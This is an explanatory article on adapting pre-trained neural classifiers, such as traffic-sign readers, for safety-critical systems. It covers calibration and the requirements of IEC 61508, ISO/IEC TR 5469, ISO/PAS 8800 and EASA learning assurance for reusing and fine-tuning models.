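# Fine-tuning existing neural classifiers for safety-critical use, and what assurance standards require

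## What it means to adapt a trained classifier for a safety-critical job

A neural classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It does this using numerical parameters, called weights, which a training procedure sets from labelled examples. Engineers fine-tune a working classifier, the source model, by training some or all of its weights further, on new data or with a new training objective. The result is the adapted model. *Deep Neural Classifiers in Safety-Critical Applications* (Bakhshi Germi, 2024) defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure could kill or seriously harm people, or badly damage property or the environment. Fine-tuning becomes a safety matter when the classifier joins such a system.

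*The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) describes a traffic-sign classifier from Mapillary, a street-imagery company that records signs on a map. A separate detector finds the signs in a street photograph and cuts them out, and a small network sorts each cut-out into one of 313 sign classes or a catch-all class for everything else. Suppose a carmaker wants a similar classifier to feed a braking function that slows the car when it reads a stop sign or a lower speed limit. Somebody can correct a misread sign on the map after the next drive past, but the braking function needs a correct reading within seconds, on the car's first approach.

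### From image to class

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, the logit, and a higher logit means stronger support for that class. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to one: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The classifier returns the class with the largest p (the argmax), and engineers usually read that p as the model's confidence. For example, if there are only three classes and a cut-out yields logits of 4 for "stop", 3 for "no entry" and 0 for "priority road", softmax gives 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the classifier returns "stop" with a confidence of 0.72.

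Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a measure of how bad the outputs are on the labelled examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln p for each example, where p is the probability the network gave to the true class. In the example above, the loss is 0.33 if the sign was a stop sign and 4.33 if it was a priority-road sign. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the expected loss is lowest exactly when the outputs match the true probabilities of the classes given the image.

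Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Real networks miss that ideal. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of 1990s design with a 110-layer one and found that the newer network was more accurate but much too confident. Their explanation is that a large network, once it classifies nearly all its training images correctly, can still lower its cross-entropy by raising its confidence. Later findings are mixed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found the newest image models of that time among the best calibrated, while *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) still describes modern networks as frequently poorly calibrated even when highly accurate.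 Overconfidence does the most harm where a system uses confidence to decide when to refer a case to a person. Penso (2025) writes in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that in medical imaging, low-confidence images go to a physician, so a confident mistake skips the review that might have caught it.

### Fine-tuning and the reasons for it

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of an earlier training run, called pre-training, instead of from random weights. Pre-training often uses a larger or more general dataset. Most of a pre-trained network turns the raw input into useful features, and only the last part, the head, turns those features into classes. *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026), which sorts sentences from accident reports, compares two ways of reusing such a network. One freezes the feature-producing part and fits a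 new classifier on its outputs. The other trains both parts together with cross-entropy. Freezing leaves the features unchanged, but joint training can shift them for every input, including inputs that resemble nothing in the new data.

The most obvious reason to start from an existing model is that neural networks need very large amounts of carefully labelled data, which Penso calls expensive and time-consuming to acquire. For the Mapillary dataset, 15 trained annotators worked through 52,453 images in three stages and drew 257,543 boxes around signs, of which 82,724 received one of the 313 class labels. Rare signs are even harder to collect, and in a Chinese dataset that Ertler and colleagues used for comparison, only 45 of the 221 classes have more than 100 examples. A carmaker collecting images with its own camera would face the same shortage, probably for some of the signs it most needs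 to classify correctly.

Pre-training helps with this. When Ertler and colleagues trained a detector and a classifier for the Chinese signs without using their own Mapillary dataset, the pair scored 89.9 out of 100 on mean average precision, which reflects both missed signs and false detections, averaged over the classes. Starting the detector from Mapillary-trained weights raised the score to 93.4, and doing the same for the classifier raised it to 95.7. In their tests of detection alone, the pre-trained detectors scored several points higher after half as many passes through the data. These average gains don't show which signs were still confused with each other.

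Cost and ownership can also be reasons to adapt an existing classifier. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, cite the expense of retraining as a reason to correct a classifier's errors afterwards, though their method adds a second-stage corrector and leaves the weights unchanged. Pre-trained models are easy to get, and Bakhshi Germi notes that the open-source libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow both offer them for fine-tuning. A carmaker might also buy its sign classifier from a supplier that hands over the weights but keeps the training images. Safety-related projects already start from pre-trained networks, including the runway detector in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which has a target failure probability of one in 10,000 landing approaches.

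A fine-tuned model's behaviour comes from both its original training data and the smaller dataset used to adapt it. This matters for safety because the team responsible for the safety-critical system may never have seen the original data, whereas developers who train a model from scratch choose their data and can inspect it.

### The vocabulary of functional safety

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety. The commission's short guide, *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a sensor that cuts a motor's power before the motor overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation also makes the motor safer, but it isn't functional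 safety because it doesn't respond to an input.

The guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the blade when somebody lifts the cover to clean it. The hazard analysis leads to a safety function, which states what the system must do. In this example, when the cover rises by 5 millimetres or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how often it might occur. A machine that could amputate a hand and is opened many times a day needs a more dependable interlock than one that could only bruise a finger once a month. The risk assessment therefore sets an integrity level, the grade of rigour that the function requires.

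IEC 61508 has four such grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs). According to the IEC's *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (2022), a SIL 1 function reduces a risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a SIL 4 function by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. If an unprotected process would kill someone about once in 10 years, a function with a reduction factor of 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years. Carmakers use a related scale, the ASIL, and aviation uses design assurance levels (DALs), which run from E up to A.

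The assurance level depends on how the classifier is used, so it can change while the task stays the same. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that reads airport signs through a camera on the aircraft. If the network only shows the signs to a pilot who is already watching the taxiway, it needs DAL D. If its output can trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking, the level rises to C, and for fully autonomous taxiing it rises to B or A, depending on the aircraft. The move from map to brakes is a similar increase, from a starting point that may have had no integrity level at all.

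Standards also distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure comes from wear or degradation, and engineers can estimate how often such failures happen but not when the next one will. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or maintenance, and it recurs under the same conditions until somebody removes the cause. The IEC overview cites a study of 34 control-system incidents, mostly in chemical plants and on machinery, in which the primary cause was the specification in 44 per cent of cases and changes after commissioning in another 20 per cent. The sample is small, but both causes are relevant to an adapted classifier, because its new job needs a specification and the model itself has been changed.

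Developers gather all of this into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

### Why a general-purpose classifier does not fit

In March 2021, a working group of engineers and researchers from the aviation, rail and car industries described where machine learning does not fit this framework. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) starts from the observation that, unlike ordinary software, a learned component gets its behaviour from data rather than instructions. It concludes that software standards, as they stood at the time, did not apply to such components.

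ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, treats software failures as systematic, not random. Delseny and colleagues object that learning is statistical by nature, so it introduces random error as well. A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, and in that sense its errors are systematic. But nobody can list the images it will get wrong, and vehicles keep encountering new images. Over many kilometres the errors therefore occur at some rate, much as hardware failures do, although replacing a part does not fix them.

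The training objective is a further problem. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the true class, not on how the rest is distributed. If the network gives a stop sign a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "give way", which would at least slow the car, or to "priority road", which would send it straight through the junction. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes this in terms of risk, which safety engineers calculate by multiplying exposure by severity. A standard loss counts every example equally, so it reflects exposure through the frequency of the examples, but severity has to be added, for instance through weights. Weighting doesn't necessarily account for severity, since developers often choose weights for another purpose. The accident-report study, for example,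 weighted its classes to make up for rare ones, not to reflect harm.

A classifier's overall score on the Mapillary benchmark can be a poor measure of its safety. Mean average precision weights each of the 313 classes equally, so a system that could not recognise stop signs at all would lose at most about 0.3 points out of 100. Harmless errors can also lower the score. Signs with the same meaning can look different from country to country, and Mapillary puts them in separate classes and counts confusing them as a mistake. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a network mistakes an unfamiliar sign ordering drivers to stop for a different sign with the same meaning, so the car still stops and no hazard follows. Before developers can train a classifier to avoid dangerous errors, someone has to specify how serious each confusion would be in a severity matrix.

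Requirements are also difficult to write, because a safety function needs a statement of what the component must do, and perception tasks are hard to define fully in words. Delseny and colleagues give the example of "pedestrian". A dictionary defines it as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. Using "person" instead includes them, but that word is also vague, and defining it further only introduces other vague terms. In practice, the labelled examples determine what the definitions leave unclear, so the white paper counts the dataset as part of the specification. The map-maker's annotators made many such decisions for traffic signs. For example, they had a special label for things that look like signs but are not, such as car stickers and reflections. A braking function that uses a classifier trained on those labels inherits the annotators' decisions, whether or not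 anyone has checked that they suit a moving car.

Developers can make part of this explicit. Dmitriev and colleagues treated their datasets as high-level requirements and listed what the images must cover, including three named airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and distances from 10 to 16 metres. Such a list describes the input domain, the range of conditions for which the developers claim that the classifier is safe, but it cannot describe what a stop sign looks like.

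The remaining difficulty is traceability. In conventional safety-related software, each requirement is linked to particular pieces of code and to tests of that code, and an assessor can follow the links in both directions. A neural network has no line of code that implements "recognise a stop sign". Nearly every image is processed by the same instructions with the same weights, so a test suite can execute all the code and, as Delseny and colleagues point out, reveal little about whether the behaviour is correct. Dmitriev and colleagues restored part of the chain by tagging each data file with the written requirement it serves, which links requirements to images, but nothing comparable links the images to the weights. This is a particular problem for fine-tuning. A programmer who edits one line of ordinary code can usually show which functions depend on it and argue that the others are unaffected.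 An engineer who fine-tunes a sign classifier to read stop signs better can't trace the effects that way, and has to find out by other means whether the classifier's recognition of speed-limit signs has changed.

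## What the standards require of a learned component

Standards committees have largely kept the existing functional-safety rules for everything around a neural network, such as the processor and the code that runs the model. They are writing new rules for the data, training and weights, because nobody can trace a requirement to a particular weight. As of late 2026, a carmaker that adapts a sign classifier for braking has a published specification to follow, but an aircraft maker that adapts a similar classifier has to work from guidance and proposals.

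### Law, standards and drafts

Standards are voluntary unless something else gives them force. The foreword to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of part 1 of the next edition of IEC 61508, describes IEC publications as recommendations for international use. A carmaker can make ISO 26262 compulsory for a supplier by writing it into a contract, and an approval authority can accept a standard as one way of meeting the law.

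The law is usually more general than the standards. For example, it requires a manufacturer to obtain approval for an aircraft without prescribing how to train a network. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, however, sets binding requirements on data, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, but it leaves those requirements for cars and aircraft to later rules for each sector.

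Published documents also differ in whether they contain requirements. An international standard contains requirements that a product can meet or fail. A technical specification or a publicly available specification (PAS) can contain requirements too, but committees publish such documents while the subject is still developing. A technical report only gives information, so no product can conform to it.

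### IEC 61508 and learned software

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. A developer conforms to it by showing that the system meets every relevant requirement with the rigour specified for its integrity level. The software part covers the written safety specification, design, coding, module testing, integration, validation and later modification. The IEC circulated a revised draft of this part in 2025.

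Each SIL sets a target for dangerous failures. For a single system that rarely has to act, the lowest rate a developer can claim is one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands. For one that acts often or continuously, it is one per billion hours. Data on component wear can support such figures for random hardware failures. The IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures, such as those of software, generally cannot be quantified, but a developer who has met all the requirements may still treat the target as achieved.

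The IEC acknowledges that inferring a failure rate from good process rests on practical experience in industry. That experience comes mainly from software that people wrote line by line, and trained networks have no comparable record. Even a team that followed every applicable step would therefore have weaker grounds for claiming the target failure rate for a trained network.

Many of the prescribed techniques are also hard to apply. ISO and the IEC examined them in a joint technical report, TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged. The report separates the general-purpose parts of an AI system, such as the libraries that run calculations on a graphics processor, from the trained model. Coding standards and restricted programming languages work for the libraries but are very difficult to apply to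 the model. Limits on module size need a unit other than lines of code, such as the number of nodes, connections or layers. Formal proof is possible for parts of the system but hardly possible for the whole.

The training tools cause a similar problem because they are usually off-the-shelf products without safety certification. TR 5469 contrasts TensorFlow, which developers use to build and train models, with TensorRT, a certified tool that converts a trained model into the form that runs in the product.

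Other techniques carry over more easily. Developers can still run black-box tests, which compare outputs with the expected answers without looking inside the model, and probabilistic tests, for which they define a target probability and a test set to measure it. Sometimes they can also write a measurable requirement. TR 5469 points to existing standards for person-detecting sensors, which require a certain number of pixels or measurement samples to return a value within a tolerance, regardless of the sensor technology. A similar rule for a sign classifier might set the smallest stop sign, in pixels, that it has to recognise.

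The report's tables mark most of the IEC 61508 techniques as applicable to AI. The tables cover elements that already fit the standard, so the marks do not show that a trained network meets it.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 places a component on two scales to decide which rules apply to it. The first is its usage level, which depends on what the component does in the system. The right-hand column below applies the levels to a traffic-sign classifier.

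| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A stop-sign reading triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | Sign readings help to diagnose a failing camera |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | The classifier labels training images for a braking function |
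| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot decide automatically | The classifier sorts recorded drives for a driver-information display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The car slows early, so an independent emergency brake has to act less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | The dashboard shows the sign, from a partition that cannot affect the brakes |

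Connecting a map-maker's network to the brakes would raise its usage level to A1, just as it would raise its integrity level. For levels A to C, TR 5469 assumes that all learning happens during development. Fine-tuning before release meets this condition, but continuing to update the classifier's weights in customers' cars does not.

The second scale is the technology class, which depends on how far known methods can show that the component is safe. Existing functional-safety standards are sufficient for class I. For class II they are only partly sufficient, but developers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. No known set of methods is adequate for class III, so technology in this class can't be used at levels A to C. One system can contain several classes. For instance, a C++ library may be in class I while the neural network it runs is in class II or III.

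One worked example in TR 5469 is a camera network for automated driving, which the report places at usage level A1 and in class II. The network qualifies for class II because its developers can name methods for each property they need, such as generalising to new images and withstanding small disturbances. This is a fairly low bar, because naming methods does not establish that they reduce the risk enough for a demanding integrity level. TR 5469 notes that their effectiveness varies with the application and the usage level.

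### Evidence in place of a specification

For class II components, TR 5469 divides the making of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, training, and producing outputs. Developers choose the properties they need at each stage, select methods that address them, and set acceptance criteria, such as a limit on estimated uncertainty. They then have to argue that these criteria are consistent with the test of acceptable risk that applies to any technology, such as the requirement that a risk be as low as reasonably practicable.

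In the automated-driving example, developers cannot fully define a pedestrian in words, so they specify the data instead. They set the amount of data, the object classes, the weather and the types of road, and write a labelling policy. In the report's illustration, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image pixel by pixel, and a third person relabels a random 10 per cent of the images.

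A large dataset could still miss the situations that cause harm, so TR 5469 ties the data to the hazard analysis with four checks:

- Every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis has corresponding data. If the analysis identified a stop sign in low sun as a risk, the dataset contains such signs.
- The test data cover all reasonable variations of each risky situation, such as different sun angles and partly hidden signs.
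- For each situation, the test data are large and diverse enough to cover the possible states of the trained system.
- The results stay stable under variations that a person would regard as the same case.

The first two checks mostly require careful record-keeping, which developers can do by attaching attributes to each image. The third is much harder to satisfy. TR 5469 relates the amount of test data to the intended probability of risk reduction and the complexity of the operating conditions, but gives no formula.

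Even well-designed data do not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour. Images added to reduce one risk can weaken the safeguards against another, and developers cannot verify each safeguard separately as they would in ordinary software. For iterative learning, TR 5469 therefore calls for regression validation, repeating earlier checks after each change.

TR 5469 recommends using several metrics, including the rate of safety-related misclassifications, instead of relying on overall accuracy. It also recommends keeping the training and test data independent, if necessary by giving the testing to a separate team or organisation. Otherwise, a network that has only adapted to familiar images could pass the tests.

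The developers also need records. TR 5469 lists documentation of the learning process and of the training, validation and test data, as well as configuration control, which tracks where the data came from, how good they are and who can access them. These records also matter for security, because someone who tampers with the training data can plant a fault that stays dormant during normal tests. This risk grows when a company rents another firm's computers for training.

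Designers can limit how much of the system needs this treatment. A second worked example describes a warehouse robot that must stop before it hits someone. A network estimates distances from camera images. Other software then turns the estimates into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a safety violation and sends a stop signal to the motor. Only the network and the depth image it produces need the new methods, since existing standards cover the rest. A carmaker could likewise keep the rule "if stop sign, then brake" in ordinary code, although that code would still depend on the classifier's output.

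### The next edition of IEC 61508 and TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to AI directly, through the technology classes. According to the IEC's draft of part 1, the standard applies to class I software on its own, applies to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, and does not cover class III software. The hardware can have a SIL in all three cases, so a certified SIL 3 processor could run a classifier whose software satisfies no SIL.

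TS 22440 has three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for part 1, describes requirements on properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, for use with the functional-safety standards. Part 2 is to give guidance on the same subjects, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a British notice of the proposal. BSI says the series applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, and includes specific details on machine learning. Part 3 will contain worked applications, and the comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* closed on 11 April 2026.

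The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027. The IEC registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June 2026, and a catalogue entry for the hardware part lists 13 November 2026 as the close of IEC voting. Until the new edition is published, the 2010 edition remains in force, and developers of a class II classifier can use TR 5469 for advice but cannot claim conformity with it.

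### Road vehicles: two standards and an extension for AI

Road-vehicle engineers already work with two safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. It assigns each hazardous event an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or no ASIL, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise when the system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation.

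A sign classifier can fail in ways covered by ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. If a memory chip fault alters one of the classifier's weights and causes it to misread a stop sign, the system has malfunctioned and ISO 26262 applies. If the chip works correctly but the classifier misreads a stop sign because snow covers half the sign, ISO 21448 applies. ISO 21448 directs developers to reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and to search for unknown ones.

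ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 for its functional insufficiencies. It covers AI that performs a vehicle function, such as recognising signs, and AI that acts as a safety mechanism for another function. It has a wider scope than ISO 21448, which applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. An engine controller that uses AI to improve performance therefore falls outside ISO 21448 but can fall within PAS 8800. According to the ISO catalogue entry, the document applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds.

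PAS 8800 sets out principles for a project-specific assurance argument, which explains why a project's evidence justifies confidence in its AI component. It does not set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk because, according to ISO, AI has a wide range of applications and the technology changes quickly. Teams can choose methods that suit their classifiers, but two teams could follow the same document and collect very different amounts of evidence. An assessor has to judge whether each argument is convincing.

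#### Clauses 7 to 15

Clause 7, on management, provides a reference life cycle for AI safety and allows iterative development, in which a team trains a model, finds weaknesses and trains it again. Fine-tuning fits this pattern. Like each of the eight clauses that follow, clause 7 ends with a list of work products, the documents and other results that the team must produce and an assessor can inspect.

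Clause 8 covers the assurance argument. The team has to establish the context where the argument holds, provide several categories of evidence and evaluate the finished argument. The clause addresses both quantitative targets and qualitative reasoning, so a measured error rate is only part of the argument. For the sign classifier, the team would also have to explain why the test images represent the roads the car will drive on.

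Under clause 9 of PAS 8800, developers turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI system. They refine the definition of the input space, limit the ways the output may be insufficient, and choose metrics and thresholds. For example, "The car must respond to stop signs" might become a maximum rate at which the classifier may mistake a stop sign for a priority-road sign, within a stated range of distances and weather. Developers use hazard analysis to determine which of these confusions matter. PAS 8800 does not cover that analysis, which remains part of the safety work on the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

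Clause 10 covers the choice of AI technology, system architecture and development measures, and an informative annex gives examples. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the annex lists transfer learning (the reuse of a model trained on another task) among the safety measures for training, along with robust learning and confidence calibration. The annex is informative, so these methods are optional, and listing transfer learning does not mean that any particular source model is approved.

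Clause 11 sets out a separate life cycle for data. The team analyses how faults in a dataset could affect safety and writes requirements for the data. It then designs and builds the dataset, checks it against those requirements, validates it and maintains it. A team that fine-tunes a bought-in model can do all this for its own images, but perhaps not for the images used to train the source model. That limitation affects whether the team may reuse the model at all.

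Clause 12 covers testing of the AI component by itself and then of the complete AI system. The team has to evaluate safety-related performance, validate safety and consider how to combine virtual and physical tests. Clause 13 adds safety analysis, in which the team looks for the causes and consequences of errors, using test results as one input. If the tests show that the classifier misses stop signs at dusk, the team has to work out why and whether another part of the vehicle would prevent harm.

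Clause 14 covers work after release, including collecting field data, evaluating new risks, taking countermeasures and periodically re-examining the assurance argument. It also covers retraining and re-approval, so a team that plans to fine-tune again needs to prepare for both. Clause 15 covers confidence in the frameworks and software tools that developers use to create the model, and gives principles for training and evaluation. It matters for a fine-tuned classifier even when the network's design is unchanged, because an error in the training software could corrupt every new set of weights.

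#### The gap with ISO 26262, and the coming revision

PAS 8800 also contains an annex on the gaps in applying ISO 26262 to machine learning. Judging by the headings in ISO's August 2024 draft, the annex concentrates on part 4 (system development) and part 6 (software) of ISO 26262. Another annex covers how to identify software units within a neural network. Under ISO 26262, developers verify software unit by unit, but a network does not divide neatly into pieces that each do one job.

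ISO already intends to replace the 2024 text, and moved its entry to the stage "to be revised" on 10 February 2026. ISO's *New work items* (2026) lists proposals for two new parts registered the same day, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements. Earlier preliminary projects for two parts with the same numbers were abandoned, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, which reproduces ISO's data, so the form of the revision is still uncertain. The 2024 specification remains available in the meantime. A carmaker starting a long project now should record which edition it used, because its assessor may later compare the work with a stricter text.

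### Aviation: learning assurance and an unfinished standard

In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must approve a new aircraft system as safe enough to fly. Aircraft software normally follows the DO-178C standard, which relies on tracing requirements to code and tests, much as IEC 61508 does. EASA has developed a counterpart for trained models called learning assurance, in which the developer does planned, systematic work to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model generalises and is robust enough for its purpose.

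EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, describes the development of a learned component as a W-shaped process. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, in which the left arm goes down from system requirements to code and the right arm goes back up through tests at each level. The W adds a peak in the middle for data and training.

At the start of the W, the developers write requirements for the component, including the operating conditions it must handle. They then collect, label and prepare data, check that the data are complete and representative, and keep separate sets for training, validation and testing. Next they choose the network's architecture, loss and training settings, and train the model. At the middle of the W, they verify the model's performance on data it has not seen.

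In the second half of the process, the developers convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify the converted version, because a step such as storing the weights with fewer digits can change its answers. Next comes an independent verification of the data and the learning, followed by a final check that the component meets its original requirements. Fine-tuning disturbs the order of these steps because somebody else has already collected data, chosen an architecture and trained the source model. The developers of the adapted model have to decide how much of that earlier work they can reconstruct or replace.

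The concept paper is guidance. It covers AI that assists a person and AI that works in a team with a person, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA moved closer to formal rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI, together with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. Acceptable means of compliance describe one way of satisfying a rule, and an applicant may propose another. EASA planned a second notice to apply the general provisions to particular areas of aviation. The text in the first notice is a draft for comment and is not binding unless EASA adopts a final version.

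Industry is writing a more detailed standard in parallel. A joint committee of SAE International, a US-based standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation electronics, has worked on it since 2019. The standard, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, will provide guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September of that year.

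The August 2025 draft covered only offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before release and does not change in service. A fine-tuned image classifier fits that description. The draft also went no higher than DAL C. That level would cover the airport-sign reader of Dmitriev and colleagues when it triggers warnings or braking, but not when the aircraft taxis autonomously. A developer aiming at DAL B or A would need further rules even after publication.

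In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but they later moved the target to 31 December 2026, so it is still a draft in early December. EUROCAE also plans a report supporting ED-324 and a study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, both due on 30 June 2027. An aircraft maker that starts fine-tuning now can organise its work around the W-shaped process and the draft standard, but should agree with the authority in advance on what evidence it will accept.

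### Common requirements and differences

The documents in all three sectors call for much the same kinds of evidence. They differ mainly in how binding they are and in how much they leave for the developer to argue.

| | Industry: TR 5469 | Road vehicles: PAS 8800 | Aviation: EASA learning assurance | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force in late 2026 | Information only; the requirements in TS 22440 are in development | Published specification, voluntary unless a contract or authority requires it; due for revision | Guidance, with NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and ED-324 as a draft standard | Only the road-vehicle document is a published text with which a developer can claim conformity |
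| Requirements | Properties and acceptance criteria for each of three stages | AI requirements derived from vehicle safety requirements, with metrics and thresholds | Requirements for the learned component and its operating conditions | PAS 8800 takes its hazards from a separate vehicle-level analysis |
| Data | Scenarios, variations, size and stability, each linked to the hazard analysis | A full dataset life cycle, including safety analysis and maintenance | Complete and representative data, with separate sets for training, validation and testing | PAS 8800 treats the dataset as a product with its own life cycle |
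| Training record | Documented learning process, with control of data origin and access | Work products for each clause, plus confidence in frameworks and tools | Planned architecture, loss and settings, followed by verification of the training | EASA separates the trained model from the version that runs on the aircraft |
| Independent verification | Independent training and test data, with separate teams or organisations as an option | Component and system tests, plus an evaluation of the assurance argument | Independent verification of the data and the learning | EASA gives this check a step of its own |
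| Operation | Field monitoring and planned responses to change | Field data, risk evaluation and periodic review of the argument | Recording of data in service for continued safety assessment | PAS 8800 gives operation a full clause, including retraining |

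## Deciding whether an existing model may be reused

Before fine-tuning starts, the team has to decide whether the source model is an acceptable starting point. Safety engineers faced a similar question long before neural networks, because safety-related systems often contain operating systems, drivers and libraries that were not written to a safety standard. The standards allow such parts if the developer can supply evidence about how they were made or how they have behaved. Downloaded weights often come with very little evidence of either kind.

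### Pre-existing software under IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers three routes for existing software that will carry out all or part of a safety function. Route 1S is for software that its supplier developed according to the standard. Under Route 2S, the developer uses a record of earlier operation to argue that the software is proven in use. Under Route 3S, the developer examines and tests software that was not developed according to the standard and does not have enough operating hours for Route 2S.

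On any of these routes, the software needs a safety manual that describes its exact configuration, the assumptions behind its safe use and the constraints on whoever integrates it. CASS (2023), a template for assessors who check software against IEC 61508, allows the integrator to create supporting evidence that the supplier never produced, but does not allow software with no evidence into a safety-related system. A carmaker with an uncommunicative supplier would therefore have to produce the missing evidence itself.

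Almost no public image classifier can qualify under Route 1S, because its makers were not following IEC 61508 when they trained it. Proven in use seems more promising, since some networks have processed enormous numbers of images, but a 2016 IEC technical specification limits such claims for software to SIL 1 and SIL 2. The developer must document all the combinations of inputs that will occur in the new use and show that they occurred with the same relative frequency in the earlier use. The hardware and the pattern of demands must also be identical.

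An image classifier can hardly meet the condition on inputs. There are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible images of just 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades of grey. The IEC suggests dividing inputs into groups mathematically, which works well when a program treats every input in a group the same way, as it might for all temperatures above 80 degrees. But a neural network may not treat all "stop signs in rain at 10 to 16 metres" the same way, since it may classify one correctly and misclassify the next.

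The condition on frequency matters even if the individual images are similar. Suppose a sign classifier misreads 0.1 per cent of clearly lit signs and 5 per cent of signs in low sun. If low sun accounts for 2 per cent of a map-maker's pictures, the classifier misreads about 0.2 per cent of signs overall. In cars that commuters drive at dawn and dusk, low sun might account for 20 per cent of pictures, and the same classifier would misread about 1.1 per cent of signs. The map-maker's record would understate the error rate in those cars by a factor of more than five.

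Records of past use are also likely to be poor. CASS calls for auditable figures on the number of copies running, their hours of operation and the faults that users found, which are then compared with the failure target for the SIL. Nobody keeps such figures for weights that anyone can download. A map-maker could count the images it has processed, but it would not know about misread signs that no one noticed.

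Fine-tuning adds a more basic obstacle, because it changes the weights and the operating record belongs to the source model. CASS accepts a record pooled from several versions only if they form an unbroken series of releases and the developer justifies the pooling quantitatively. Freezing most of the layers does not solve this, because the record covers the old classifier's final answers, and the new classifier combines the features from those layers differently.

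That leaves Route 3S. According to CASS, the developer needs a full requirements specification for the new application, a sufficiently precise design specification, and documented reviews and tests of all parts of the code. The developer must identify and deal with all credible ways the software could fail. The developer must also remove, disable or isolate functions that the new system does not need, or test them for interference.

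A carmaker can write the requirements for its sign classifier, review the code that runs the network, and describe the architecture exactly, but the architecture description would be the same whether the weights were good or useless. Route 3S is still the most useful of the three routes as a list of tasks, but a trained network also needs the evidence on data and training that the newer AI documents describe.

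### Qualification and classification for road vehicles

ISO 26262 likewise separates the qualification of existing software components from the proven-in-use argument. The worked example of a proven-in-use argument in the guideline part, ISO (2012), defines the candidate, analyses what has changed, and then addresses target values. The analysis of changes is a problem for a fine-tuned classifier, for the same reason as under IEC 61508.

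Qualification suits fairly simple components, so the committee added ISO/PAS 8926 for software that was not developed to ISO 26262. The published text, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), requires developers to keep the evidence for such software up to date as part of the safety case. The final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), explains how to classify a component by uncertainty about how it was developed, which makes hidden faults more likely, and by its complexity, which makes them harder to find. A company can set a complexity limit above which it does not recommend using the component.

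The draft defines provenance as information about the origins, custody and ownership of software and its associated data. For a classifier, the associated data would reasonably include the training images. Every claim must also refer to the specific version and configuration the developer proposes to integrate. Many people have published weights for the ResNet-50 architecture, for example, so a team using it would have to identify one particular weights file.

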